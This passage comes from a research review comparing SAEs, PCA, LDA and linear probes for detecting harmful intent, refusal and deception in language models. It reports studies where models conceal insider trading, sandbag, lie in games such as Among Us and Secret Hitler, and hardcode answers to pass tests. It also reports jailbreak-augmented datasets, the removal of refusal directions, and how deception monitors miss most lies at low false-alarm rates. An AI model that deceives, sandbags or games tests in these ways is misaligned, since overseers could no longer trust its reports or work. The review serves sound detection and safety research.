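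The mixture's high scores need more caution. The researchers trained it on the benchmark's own training prompts and reported the best of several settings, whereas the public SAEs learned from general text. The mixture had only 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL, so the centres could easily come to represent distinctions that the task tests. Indeed, the RAVEL scores were almost unchanged when Gemma's mask could use only the centres. On the multiple-choice task, the same restriction cut accuracy from about 80 to 39 per cent, so the position of the answer depended on variation within regions.

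A single factor analysis of the whole activation space matched the mixture on RAVEL. The mixture's advantage over PCA on RAVEL therefore can't come from dividing the space into regions, and may come from the noise model or the training set-up. On multiple-choice questions, the single factor analysis reached about 35 per cent on both models, half the mixture's accuracy or less.

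## Finding refusal and harmful intent

Most concepts in the tests so far, such as news topics and continents, go with particular words, but harmful intent often does not. For example, a prompt that asks a model to count the words in a request for a bomb recipe contains every dangerous word of that request, even though answering it does no harm. A detector that has only learned to recognize crime-related words will wrongly flag this prompt as harmful.

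In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used such prompts to test whether SAEs help with a task that matters outside interpretability. Like Kantamneni and colleagues, they expected a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents to overfit less than an ordinary linear probe, and so to perform better on unfamiliar prompts.

### The DeepMind test

The researchers used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. They added a jailbreak to some harmful prompts. A jailbreak is text meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. They still labeled these prompts "harmful" whether or not the jailbreak worked. They also wrapped some prompts in instructions that make a dangerous-looking text harmless. The out-of-distribution test changed the sources, jailbreaks and wrappers at once.

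| | Training | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench, Alpaca | AdvBench, an over-refusal benchmark, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-play prompts, one adversarial suffix | Two other prompts |
| Harmless wrappers | Count the words; ignore one item in a list | Repeat in capitals; find synonyms |
| Examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |

The validation set contained another 1,014 examples of the same kind as the training data. The probes used layer 20, where results were most reliable. Using each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt worked about as well as using its value at the token that ends the user's turn.

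The linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE latent could not fit the training set. A classifier using five or more latents came close to the linear probe, and one using about 20 fitted the training prompts and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. But it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

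They suspected that the training data was the problem, because Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model were trained on ordinary documents formatted as user prompts and not on real conversations. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe, and in some cases the best single latent then performed nearly as well as the probe. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data did no better than fine-tuning, and adding the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning data made no measurable difference.

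The linear probe's score may overstate how well linear probes work in general. Smith and colleagues had used SAE latents to find and remove formatting differences between their sources, which also helped the linear probe. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious prompts lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar data. It also compares malicious prompts with cleaned versions that have the same structure but innocent content. The two sets fell close together in a PCA plot, which is consistent with the activations mainly reflecting prompt structure. The wrapped prompts in DeepMind's training data may have made its probe less reliant on structure.

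### Why a few latents were not enough

One possible reason is that the SAE throws away part of the signal. To check this, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions and compared it with the probe on the original activations.

| SAE | Loss on training prompts | Loss on new prompts of the same kind | Loss out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.002 | 0.048 |
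| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.002 | 0.039 |

If these figures are differences in AUROC, the measure used for the original probe, the out-of-distribution score falls from 0.999 to about 0.95. Sparse probing can't be the cause, because this probe can use everything in the reconstruction, however many latents it came from. The SAE therefore loses information that matters on unfamiliar prompts, and a validation set of familiar prompts would hardly have shown the loss. Any further loss in a five-latent classifier comes from using only five latents.

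That further loss might mean that harmful intent consists of many separate concepts, but the signal in the training data can't be spread evenly over as many as 20. If harmful prompts came in 20 equally common kinds, each with its own perfect latent, a five-latent classifier would catch a quarter of the harmful prompts and guess on the rest, for an AUROC of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.625. The real five-latent classifiers did far better than that on familiar prompts. The unfamiliar prompts may still have included kinds of harm that the chosen latents did not cover.

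The results fit poorly with another suggestion, that "harmful" is a vague category that depends on who wrote the labels. As the researchers point out, a probe fitted to one set of arbitrary judgements would be unlikely to sort prompts from other collections almost perfectly. Fine-tuning also improved the single latents without changing any labels, so the dictionary caused at least part of the problem.

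The way the researchers selected latents may also have contributed. They used difference in averages or L1-penalized regression to choose the latents that best separated the training prompts. These methods could choose a latent that accurately tracks role-play or blunt instructions if it happens to separate HarmBench from Alpaca. The classifier would then do well on familiar prompts and worse on others, as it did. This doesn't explain why the linear probe, trained on the same prompts, didn't have the same problem. Smith and colleagues guess that there are several causes, and they are no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on this task.

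The team put less effort into SAE research afterwards. They left open whether clustering or other dictionary-learning methods could do similar work with fewer resources. Their test would suit PCA or ICA components well, but they ran it only on SAEs and linear probes.

### Fitting a harm direction with labels

Llorente-Saguer compared six ways of choosing a single direction in 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The models came from four families, each with a base version, an instruction-tuned version and a version with the refusal direction removed. The methods that use labels learned from 100 harmful AdvBench prompts and 100 harmless Alpaca prompts. The test also included three collections not used for fitting. The table gives averages over the 12 models.

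| Direction | Labelled examples | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized for a smooth version of AUROC | Harmful and harmless | 0.982 | 80% |
| Difference-in-means | Harmful and harmless | 0.975 | 71% |
| Optimized, scored by angle | Harmful and harmless | 0.962 | 61% |
| First principal component | Harmless only | 0.665 | 1% |
| Random | None | 0.641 | 3% |
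| Average harmless prompt, scored by angle | Harmless only | 0.607 | Under 1% |

The last column matters more to anyone running a monitor. Even at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, a service with a million harmless requests a day would have 10,000 false alarms daily. The top two methods differ by only 0.007 in AUROC, but one detects 9 more harmful prompts in every hundred than the other.

The first principal component did only slightly better than a random direction, and in four of the 12 models it did worse. For the bottom three rows, Llorente-Saguer chose the direction's sign after seeing the test labels, so even a useless direction would usually score a little above 0.5. The component was on average 82 degrees from the difference-in-means direction, so the main way harmless prompts vary has little to do with harm. However, this is a weak test of PCA because it used only one component and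 the fitting data contained no harmful prompts from which PCA could have learned the difference.

Llorente-Saguer also argues that the harm signal is concentrated in one direction. After he removed the difference-in-means from the activations of the four instruction-tuned models and fitted a new direction, the average AUROC fell to 0.60 for one way of summarizing the tokens and 0.78 for another. Much of that fall results from the removal itself, which makes the averages of the two groups equal on the fitting data, so no other linear direction can separate them there by their averages. A large fall would therefore be likely even if the model used many harm-related directions.

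Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, used linear discriminant analysis (LDA), another classical method that needs labels. It corrects the difference-in-means for variation within each group:

w ∝ S⁻¹(average of harmful − average of harmless)

where S is the covariance within the groups. Suppose the averages differ by 1 in each of two dimensions, but the variance within each group is 1 in the first dimension and 9 in the second. The difference-in-means weights both equally, and the groups end up 0.63 standard deviations apart. LDA gives the noisy dimension one ninth of the weight, and the groups end up 1.05 standard deviations apart.

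Mohammad and Bayazıt fitted such a direction at every layer and projected the prompt's last token onto each one. For harmful prompts the projection tended to rise from layer to layer, while for harmless ones it stayed flat or fluctuated. A small neural network classified each prompt from seven numbers describing how its projection changed across layers. The table shows the average F1 score for each method of choosing directions, with everything else kept the same.

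| Direction at each layer | OLMo 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 89.3 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Difference-in-means | 88.5 | 85.8 | 85.5 |
| PCA on the residuals of harmful prompts | 88.1 | 85.4 | 85.1 |
| Random | 79.9 | 77.2 | 76.9 |

Random directions do well here because the network that reads the curve learns from labels, so their scores of 77 to 80 are a more useful baseline than guessing. The small differences at the top should be interpreted with caution. The gaps between the bottom three rows are identical to one decimal place in all three models, which is surprising for separate experiments.

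PCA comes within about a point of LDA in this table, but its result depended on labels, both to select the harmful prompts for PCA and to train the classifier that used its directions. Neither this result nor the success of difference-in-means shows that PCA or ICA, fitted to unlabelled activations, would return a component for harmful intent.

### What happens without labels

Several papers run PCA on harmful and harmless prompts together, mostly to plot them. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024), the two kinds of prompts separate visibly in the first two components, although the researchers used labels to draw the boundary. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) includes a model in which they separate only when a third component is plotted.

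These plots make PCA look better than it would on ordinary traffic, because PCA finds common concepts more easily than rare ones. The difference between the two groups adds about 25 times as much variance when half the prompts are harmful as when one in a hundred is. A researcher who assembles an even mixture is therefore using prior knowledge of which prompts are harmful to make the difference easier for PCA to find. For example, in *Watch the Weights* (2025), PCA separated prompts containing a hidden trigger from the rest when there were 313 of them, but not when there were 10.

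In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, then fitted a linear map W from the activations before training to those after it. If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, so they applied a singular value decomposition to W − I. In later layers, the largest component predicted refusal about as well as a supervised probe. Some smaller components responded to narrower cues, such as the words "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical".

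As a baseline, Pan and colleagues took components directly from the trained model's activations, but even the best of these failed to predict refusal. This is the closest thing to a direct test of unsupervised PCA on refusal. The successful components came from comparing two models, one of which the researchers had just trained to refuse, so the training data provided the supervision that labels would otherwise provide.

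In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) also compared models before and after alignment training. He subtracted the base model's activations from the chat model's on 200 harmful prompts and took the top singular vector of the differences. The table shows this vector's cosine similarity with the difference-in-means refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues.

| Model | Plain difference | Same chat template for both models | Harmless prompts' average shift subtracted as well |
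|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The improvement in the last column has a simple source. Write H and N for the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. After the subtraction, the average of the columns is

(H_chat − H_base) − (N_chat − N_base) = (H_chat − N_chat) − (H_base − N_base)

The first bracketed term on the right-hand side is the refusal direction. Nakamura did not centre the data before the decomposition, so a large average tends to dominate the top singular vector. The method therefore recovers the refusal direction largely because someone sorted the prompts into harmful and harmless ones.

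In causal tests, the top components that Nakamura found without this subtraction affected refusals more than random directions did. But the order of the components did not reliably predict their effect on refusals. In Llama, the second component accounted for the second-largest share of the change but had almost no effect on refusals. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) adds that a direction with a strong effect on refusals in one model may not be specific to safety and may not survive further fine-tuning.

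Tensor decomposition extends the product D × Z to arrays with three or more axes, and each component is a product of one vector per axis. *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?* (2025) found these components without labels, then trained a classifier on them to recognize jailbreaks, with promising preliminary results. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) uses the same family of methods. A classifier can succeed using a set of components even if none of them isolates harmful intent.

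No study appears to have fitted ICA to refusal data without labels and checked whether a component isolates refusal or harmful intent, and there is no well-known test of this kind for non-negative factorization or k-means. A fair test would fit each method to ordinary conversations, where harmful requests are rare, then choose components using one labelled dataset and score them on another.

### Refusal vectors as sums of latents

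SAEs have had more attention here, partly because researchers can use them to decompose a direction they already have. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* uses gradient pursuit, a relative of matching pursuit, to rebuild a refusal vector for Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini from a few SAE dictionary directions. A vector built from only two latents influenced refusals at least as well as the original. One latent was most active on warnings about obscene content, the other on apologies. Two other procedures picked the same pair, including a simple comparison of average latent values on harmful and harmless prompts.

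The result is suggestive but fragile. The original vector came indirectly from an altered copy of the model, so it may have been easy to improve on. The scores came from 100 prompts and got worse with too many or too few latents. A vector for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, was split into three latents with vague meanings, and the vector rebuilt from them worked less well. When asked whether everyone should eat candy for every meal, the model first agreed and then explained why it was a bad idea. On two Gemma models, no sparse combination of latents reproduced the sycophancy effect.

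Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, tested whether SAEs can remove noise from difference-in-means vectors. They kept only the latents that differed most between positive and negative examples and calculated the difference-in-means from those. For refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, the ordinary vector succeeded on 34 per cent of the 50 test prompts and the best denoised vector on 32 per cent, a difference of one prompt. For some other concepts, denoised vectors succeeded on a few more prompts than ordinary ones.

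A decomposition can be informative without giving a better vector. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* covers 11 categories, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. The difference-in-means directions for these categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. For each category, the researchers ranked SAE latents by how much more often each was active just before a correct refusal than before a correct answer. The combined contribution of the top latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97 with the category's own direction. This close agreement is partly expected, because both came from the same kind of labelled contrast.

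A small core of latents recurred across categories, alongside many that belonged to one or a few, such as those for legal disclaimers. This overlap helps explain why strengthening any of the 11 directions made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests, though the wording varied by direction. The description given to a "refusal latent" can also depend on the prompts used to find it. Some shared latents received harm-related descriptions when the prompts came from one benchmark and descriptions about the model's abilities when they came from another.

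*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) separates latents for harm from latents for refusal. It compares seven kinds of harmful request, treating latents common to all seven as refusal latents and latents specific to one kind as harm latents. Interventions supported this division, since the refusal latents had a stronger effect on refusal and the harm latents appeared to act through them. The result agrees with that of Zhao, Huang and colleagues, who used labels to find separate directions for harm and refusal.

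Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, split refusal differently. They separately compared harmful requests and questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?", with neutral questions. In Gemma 2 9B, the two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.25, an angle of about 75 degrees. The harm direction had a similarity of 0.68 with the ordinary difference-in-means refusal direction, and the self-reference direction had a similarity of 0.24. The exact angles deserve little weight, because with only ten prompts per group and 3,584 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate any two groups perfectly.

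The causal evidence is better. When the researchers asked the model about itself and added a harm direction, it still refused, but words and phrases about danger and harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate was 1.1 to 2.2. Part of the increase came from stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", which were included in the count. In another test, the researchers turned up the latents associated with harm while asking the model 50 harmless questions. It refused 8 of them, and once called learning a language "potentially dangerous".

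The labels of those latents match the target concepts much less clearly than their effects do. Of the 15 latents that ranked highest for the harm direction, only three had descriptions directly about harm, such as illegal drug transactions. Four concerned related subjects, including biology procedures, programming and security credentials, and another four concerned the form of the conversation. For self-reference, two of the 15 fitted the concept and six concerned questions and answers in general. Khindkar and Povarova had compared prompts about nerve gas, cocaine and hacking with questions about the speed of light and the capital of Australia, so latents for chemistry or computing would separate the groups even if they had nothing to do with harm. DeepMind's sparse classifiers could easily have relied on some latents of this kind too.

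## Finding deception

Researchers can usually recognise a harmful request by reading it, but a lie can look just like an honest mistake. Under stricter definitions of deception, the label also depends on what the model was trying to achieve. This makes it hard to build a test set and to tell whether a component tracks deception or something that accompanies it.

### What counts as a lie

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) defines lying as intentionally stating something false, and deception as any statement or action, true or false, that aims to mislead for advantage. In the paper, language models play the game of the same name, in which impostors secretly kill crewmates and must avoid suspicion. An impostor who changes the subject to something true deceives without lying. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed 1,100 such games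 and found mostly equivocation rather than outright lies. A component that detects only false statements would miss much of this deception.

Even when a model clearly says something false, people disagree about the label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, are mainly interested in strategic deception, where a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They doubt that the usual test cases qualify, for three reasons:

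- The behaviour may be a reflex. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may just be carrying out that training, without aiming to make Alice believe anything.
- The model may be playing a part. In a widely used insider-trading test, it acts as a trading bot called Alpha, receives an illegal tip, and later has to tell its boss whether it used the tip. It may treat this as fiction. In a similar scenario about a secret service agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro added stage directions such as "I snap to attention".
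- The prompt may change what the model treats as true. After a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it was very hard to get it to say otherwise. Its claim to be Qwen may therefore not have been a lie.

A narrower approach is to look for knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that contradict what the model itself treats as true. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to detect them. Sometimes the transcript contains the evidence, as when a model misreports the result of a tool it has just used, but not always. For example, two models might both deny having a certain hidden goal when researchers trained only one of them to pursue it, so the denials look alike but only one is a lie. A supervised probe separated the two sets of activations in this case with an AUROC of 0.995, even though it was trained mainly on falsehoods that the transcript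 reveals. Activations can therefore contain information about a lie that is missing from the text. But this probe was a small transformer that read many tokens and several layers, so its success doesn't imply that a single component could detect the same lies.

A high AUROC also does not guarantee that a detector will catch most deception at a low false alarm rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a linear probe for falsification by AI agents. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8 per cent of the deceptive cases at a false alarm rate of 2 per cent, and 18.9 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent.

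### Selecting principal components

Role-play is an easy way to collect lies, so many probes learn from it. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, asked whether PCA could help such a probe work elsewhere. They used the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and the following procedure:

1. Take the model's responses to role-play prompts that give it a chance to lie. After removing the responses that GPT-4o had labelled ambiguous, they had 172 deceptive and 59 honest ones.
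2. Average the layer 15 activations over each response, give every dimension the same variance, fit PCA, and keep the first 100 components.
3. Choose a subset of these components.
4. Train a logistic regression probe on the role-play labels, using only the coefficients on the chosen components.
5. Test the probe on other kinds of deception without retraining it.

One test set consisted of trading reports in which the model either admits or conceals that it used an insider tip. Another covered sandbagging, where the model follows an instruction to do badly on certain tasks. In a third, the model had already hidden its insider trading and then had to confirm that it had done nothing wrong. The ordinary probe scored 0.874 on this third set, which left little room for improvement.

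To choose components without labels from the new domains, Yoo and Skapars used GPT-5-mini as a judge. For each component, they gave it the eight role-play examples with the highest activations and the eight with the lowest. The model described how the two groups differed, then rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They instructed it to give low ratings to components that only reflected habits of wording. They ran the ratings twice and kept the 19 components that scored 6, the highest rating given, both times.

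| Probe | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components chosen by the judge | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with labels from the new domain | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new domain, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The last row shows that the 100 components contained most of the information needed to detect deception. The ordinary role-play probe did badly because it weighted the wrong directions.

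For the third row, the researchers added one component at a time, always choosing the one that most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the new domain, and treated the result as an upper bound. Measured against that bound, the judge closed 78 per cent of the gap on insider-trading reports and 25 per cent on sandbagging. The sandbagging gain is probably more than noise, since an AUROC near 0.6 on 621 responses has a standard error of about 0.02. However, 0.662 is still a poor score.

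### Why variance was a bad guide

The 19 components with the most variance did much worse than the judge's 19 on both of these test sets. PCA's ranking by variance was therefore no help, and keeping only the leading components would have discarded most of the useful ones. When the label-guided search used all the insider-trading reports, it picked 13 components, only three of which were among the first 19 by variance.

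The five components that the ordinary probe relied on most were all among the first 12. According to the judge's descriptions, several of them captured the style of the role-play answers. Component 7, for example, partly responded to an explicit "No", which is a common way to lie in a scenario built around an awkward question. Component 62 distinguished denying or deflecting from giving details, a contrast that is more likely to carry over to a trading report.

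Choosing the components that best separated honest from deceptive responses in the new domain did not reliably work either. On sandbagging, the resulting probe did worse than guessing. This can happen if, for example, a component is +1 for lies and −1 for honest answers in role-play, but the reverse in sandbagging. The component separates both data sets perfectly, but a probe that learned its sign from role-play would get every sandbagging case wrong.

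The judge's ratings do seem informative. The label-guided search chose five components for more than one test set, and three of these had the judge's top rating. Five components picked at random would include three or more of the 19 top-rated components only about 5 per cent of the time. But the judge gave component 9 a rating of only 3, even though the search chose it for both insider-trading reports and sandbagging. Its description, a contrast between medical leave and project status, has no obvious connection with lying.

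The result is limited evidence about PCA as an unsupervised method, because the probe still learned from labelled lies and PCA was fitted to responses of which about three quarters were deceptive. There is no evidence here that PCA on ordinary text would return the same components. The fit also used only 231 responses in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so the later components could change a lot with a different sample.

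Yoo and Skapars also did not run a control with 19 random components. Dropping most of the high-variance components might improve transfer by itself, regardless of how the judge rated the rest. The 81 components that the judge rejected did worse than the 19 it kept, but they included most of the high-variance ones. Yoo and Skapars did not remove any components while the model was generating text, so they did not test whether the descriptions identify what drives its answers.

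They compared the directions of the principal components with those of a public SAE's latents, but did not run the SAE as a competing method. Later components had weaker matches. Since many of the useful components came late, their nearest SAE latents may be poor substitutes. A probe could still combine several latents to recover the same information, but nobody has tested that in this setting.

### SAE latents with "deception" in the label

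A seemingly quick way to find deception with SAEs is to search the public latent descriptions for words such as "deception" and watch the latents that match. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried this with a game modelled on *Secret Hitler*. They gave the model a made-up transcript of the first rounds and told it that it was the secret leader of one faction. The other players then demanded to know which side it was on. All 38 models in the main test lied at least once, although the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30.

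In a Gemma 2 model, most of the latents expected to activate during these lies did not, including those labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". Only one, which concerned secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. The researchers also turned more than 100 deception-related latents up or down in Llama 3.3 70B, but the model still claimed "I am a Snail" when it was the leader of the slugs. Turning down a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them, so the steering tool worked.

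This is good evidence against relying on the labels, but weaker evidence against the latents themselves. A latent that activates on stories about betrayal may well not activate when the model itself lies, while another latent might track such lies under an unrelated label or no label. In AxBench, latents chosen with labelled examples were much better detectors than those chosen by description, so better latents may well exist even when a search by description fails. The objection from Smith and colleagues also applies to the game. The prompt told the model to play ruthlessly to win, so its lies may be moves in a game rather than attempts to fool anyone.

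Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used a better method, choosing latents by their activity. They compared answers to factual questions given under instructions to be honest or dishonest, looked for the latents whose activity differed most between the two, and tested ten of them on the *Among Us* games. A latent described as promoting honesty separated impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.967, and one for acts of deception scored 0.851. Four others scored exactly 0.5, the score of a latent that is never active. A latent for contexts involving deception scored 0.182, so it was more active for crewmates, possibly because crewmates spend more time discussing other players' lies.

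Some SAE latents can therefore detect something related to deception on unfamiliar data. Luck may have slightly raised the score of 0.967, since it is the best of ten on the test data. A larger worry is that the label was the player's role, which the prompt states. A latent that responds to being an impostor, or to plans for killing crewmates, would score well even on turns when the player says nothing false.

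Steering with the top latents did not make the impostors honest. At low strength their behavior didn't change, and at high strength they began to hallucinate. Linear probes detected deception in the game with AUROCs of 0.94 or more, but the probes ran on Microsoft's Phi-4 and the SAE was for Llama 3.3 70B, so we can't tell from these results which method is better.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave a Llama model 149 insider-trading prompts and compared SAE activations for responses that made the trade with those for responses that refused. The two groups formed visible clusters in a two-dimensional plot. But the latents that differed most were for quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. Responses that make the trade contain an order, so these latents may have registered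 only the order's format. The comparison also tested whether the model made an illegal trade, not whether it lied about it afterwards.

The forum post *43 sae features differentiate concealment from confession in 1* reports latents that separated concealing from confessing responses in a specially trained version of Llama 3.3 70B. The difference disappeared when the analysis covered the whole conversation instead of just the response.

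### SAE latents against raw activations

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, made a more controlled comparison. They trained the same probes on activations from layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B and on the 131,072 SAE latents for that layer. The training data was a set of 1,000 examples that included made-up facts, omissions and exaggerations. The test used four kinds of lie from an existing benchmark:

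- In the convincing game, the model has to persuade the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- In gender secret, researchers trained the model to know the user's gender but keep it secret, and it denies knowing.
- In harm-pressure choice, the model gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about a dangerous subject, although it gave the right answer in another context.
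- In harm-pressure knowledge, the model denies knowing how to do something dangerous.

Each cell of the table gives the AUROC with raw activations, then with SAE latents.

| Probe | Harm-pressure choice | Harm-pressure knowledge | Convincing game | Gender secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.51 / 0.46 |
| With products of features | 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.54 / 0.48 | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.48 / 0.43 |
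| Truth and polarity | 0.48 / 0.47 | 0.38 / 0.34 | 0.66 / 0.65 | 0.46 / 0.44 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.48 / 0.49 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.53 / 0.63 | 0.44 / 0.45 |
| Repeated removal of directions | 0.48 / 0.47 | 0.36 / 0.30 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.50 / 0.45 |
| Follow-up question | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.41 | 0.48 / 0.46 | 0.58 / 0.56 |
| Trained on the same kind of lie | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.77 / 0.78 |

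The follow-up probe reads the activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No". The last row shows results from the same activations, but with half of each test set used for training and the other half for testing.

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that SAE latents perform about as well as raw activations. In the first six rows, the scores are similar mostly because both failed. The average AUROC is 0.50 with raw activations and 0.49 with SAE latents, which is no better than guessing. The last row is better evidence, because the probes there did learn to separate the classes, and they did so nearly as well with SAE latents as with raw activations.

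The AUROCs hardly support the researchers' view that harm pressure is the main exception, where SAE latents improved some scores. Two probes gained 0.01 on harm-pressure choice, while on harm-pressure knowledge the SAE latents scored lower in all seven rows. One probe did catch more lies about knowledge with SAE latents, 36 per cent instead of 20, but its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.48. It was probably flagging more answers overall, both honest and dishonest. The largest gain from SAE latents was in the convincing game, where difference-in-means rose from 0.53 to 0.63.

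In Mistral Small 3.1, logistic regression on raw activations scored only 0.13 or 0.14 on harm-pressure knowledge, depending on the layer. These scores are so far below 0.5 that reversing the probe's sign would have made it a fairly good detector. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents direct fabrication and false denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. Another possibility is that the probe learned something unrelated to lying. Every lie in this test set is a denial, so a probe that gave low scores to cautious, unhelpful answers would produce the same pattern.

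The labels here are also disputable. When Smith and colleagues tried an earlier version of the harm-pressure questions on Gemma 3 27B, the model often picked a wrong answer and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan, which is hardly an attempt to deceive.

### Truth directions and the model's answer

The "truth and polarity" probe fits one direction for whether a statement is true and another for whether it is affirmative or negated. A probe trained only on a truth direction from affirmative sentences may label negated sentences false because they are negated. For example, "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" are both false, but only the second is negated. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) used a truth direction of this kind in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The model was told to give the wrong answer when labeling factual statements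 "True" or "False", and the direction still separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

They then used an SAE with 16,384 latents to find out which parts of this direction affect the answer. If w is the truth direction and dᵢ the direction of latent i, the probe's score is approximately

w·x ≈ sum over i of zᵢ(w·dᵢ)

where zᵢ is the latent's activation. One way to rank the latents is by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely each one lines up with the probe. Another is by gradient, which estimates how much a small change in the latent would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The two rankings had only 2 of their top 16 latents in common, and 12 of their top 100.

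The researchers removed sets of 16 latents and counted how often the model's answer changed. The "shared" set contains latents that rank high on both lists. The "weighted by activation" set contains the latents that contribute most to the probe's score, accounting for how active each one is.

| Latents removed | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted by activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
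| Shared | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the truth direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The latents closest to the truth direction moved the probe's score three times as much as the shared set, but changed half as many answers. Listing the probe's closest latents would therefore explain its score better than it would explain the model's answers.

The paper's title suggests a wider gap between probe and behaviour than these numbers show. Removing the whole truth direction changed 18.1 per cent of answers, so the direction affects the model's answers. The most effective set of latents also came from the probe, without gradients. The mistake was to judge latents by w·dᵢ without accounting for their activation. A latent with a w·dᵢ of 0.5 and an activation of 0.1 adds 0.05 to the score, while one with a w·dᵢ of 0.1 and an activation of 10 adds 1.

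The researchers could not use these findings to make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared latents changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The latents push the model towards saying "True", whether or not that is correct.

Tiwari and colleagues also tried to explain a probe for a different kind of dishonesty, in which Qwen3 8B writes code that passes the visible tests by hardcoding their answers. The SAE's reconstruction kept only 26 per cent of the probe's margin between the two classes. Removing the 50 most relevant latents flipped 32.7 per cent of the probe's predictions on the reconstructions, but only 2.1 per cent on the real activations. DeepMind's harmful-intent test had already shown that an SAE can lose information a probe needs. Here the loss was large enough to make any explanation in terms of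 latents misleading, which is a reason to check the reconstruction before interpreting a probe this way.

### No direct comparison yet

No study appears to have compared PCA, ICA, k-means or non-negative factorization with SAE latents on the same deception data. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026), a small study, applies both PCA and an SAE to the same activations, but it concerns contradiction and paradox rather than lying. Lee tested Gemma 3 4B on 85 statements, such as "This sentence is false" and descriptions of a square circle, along with coherent versions for comparison. A supervised probe distinguished coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where guessing would score 0.5.

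Neither unsupervised method isolated the difference clearly. At layer 12, the first principal component explained 92.2 per cent of the variance, but it almost entirely reflected the length of the activation (r = 0.99995). After Lee scaled every activation to the same length, that share fell to 26.1 per cent. Several of the SAE latents that seemed to distinguish the categories also correlated with length, at up to 0.91. The most selective latent was active only on paradoxes, but on just 9 per cent of them, or about three statements. Lee used the same 85 statements to select the latents and to display them, and presents them only as candidates.

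With a few changes, the experiment by Yoo and Skapars could provide the missing comparison. The judge could rate SAE latents and ICA components in the same way as principal components, and the same role-play probe could then use 19 of each. Testing the probe on random sets of 19 as well would show how much the judge's selection helps. The public SAEs were trained on general text, while PCA was fitted only to role-play responses, so a fair comparison would also require fitting all the methods to the same activations.

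## Finding features nobody thought to look for

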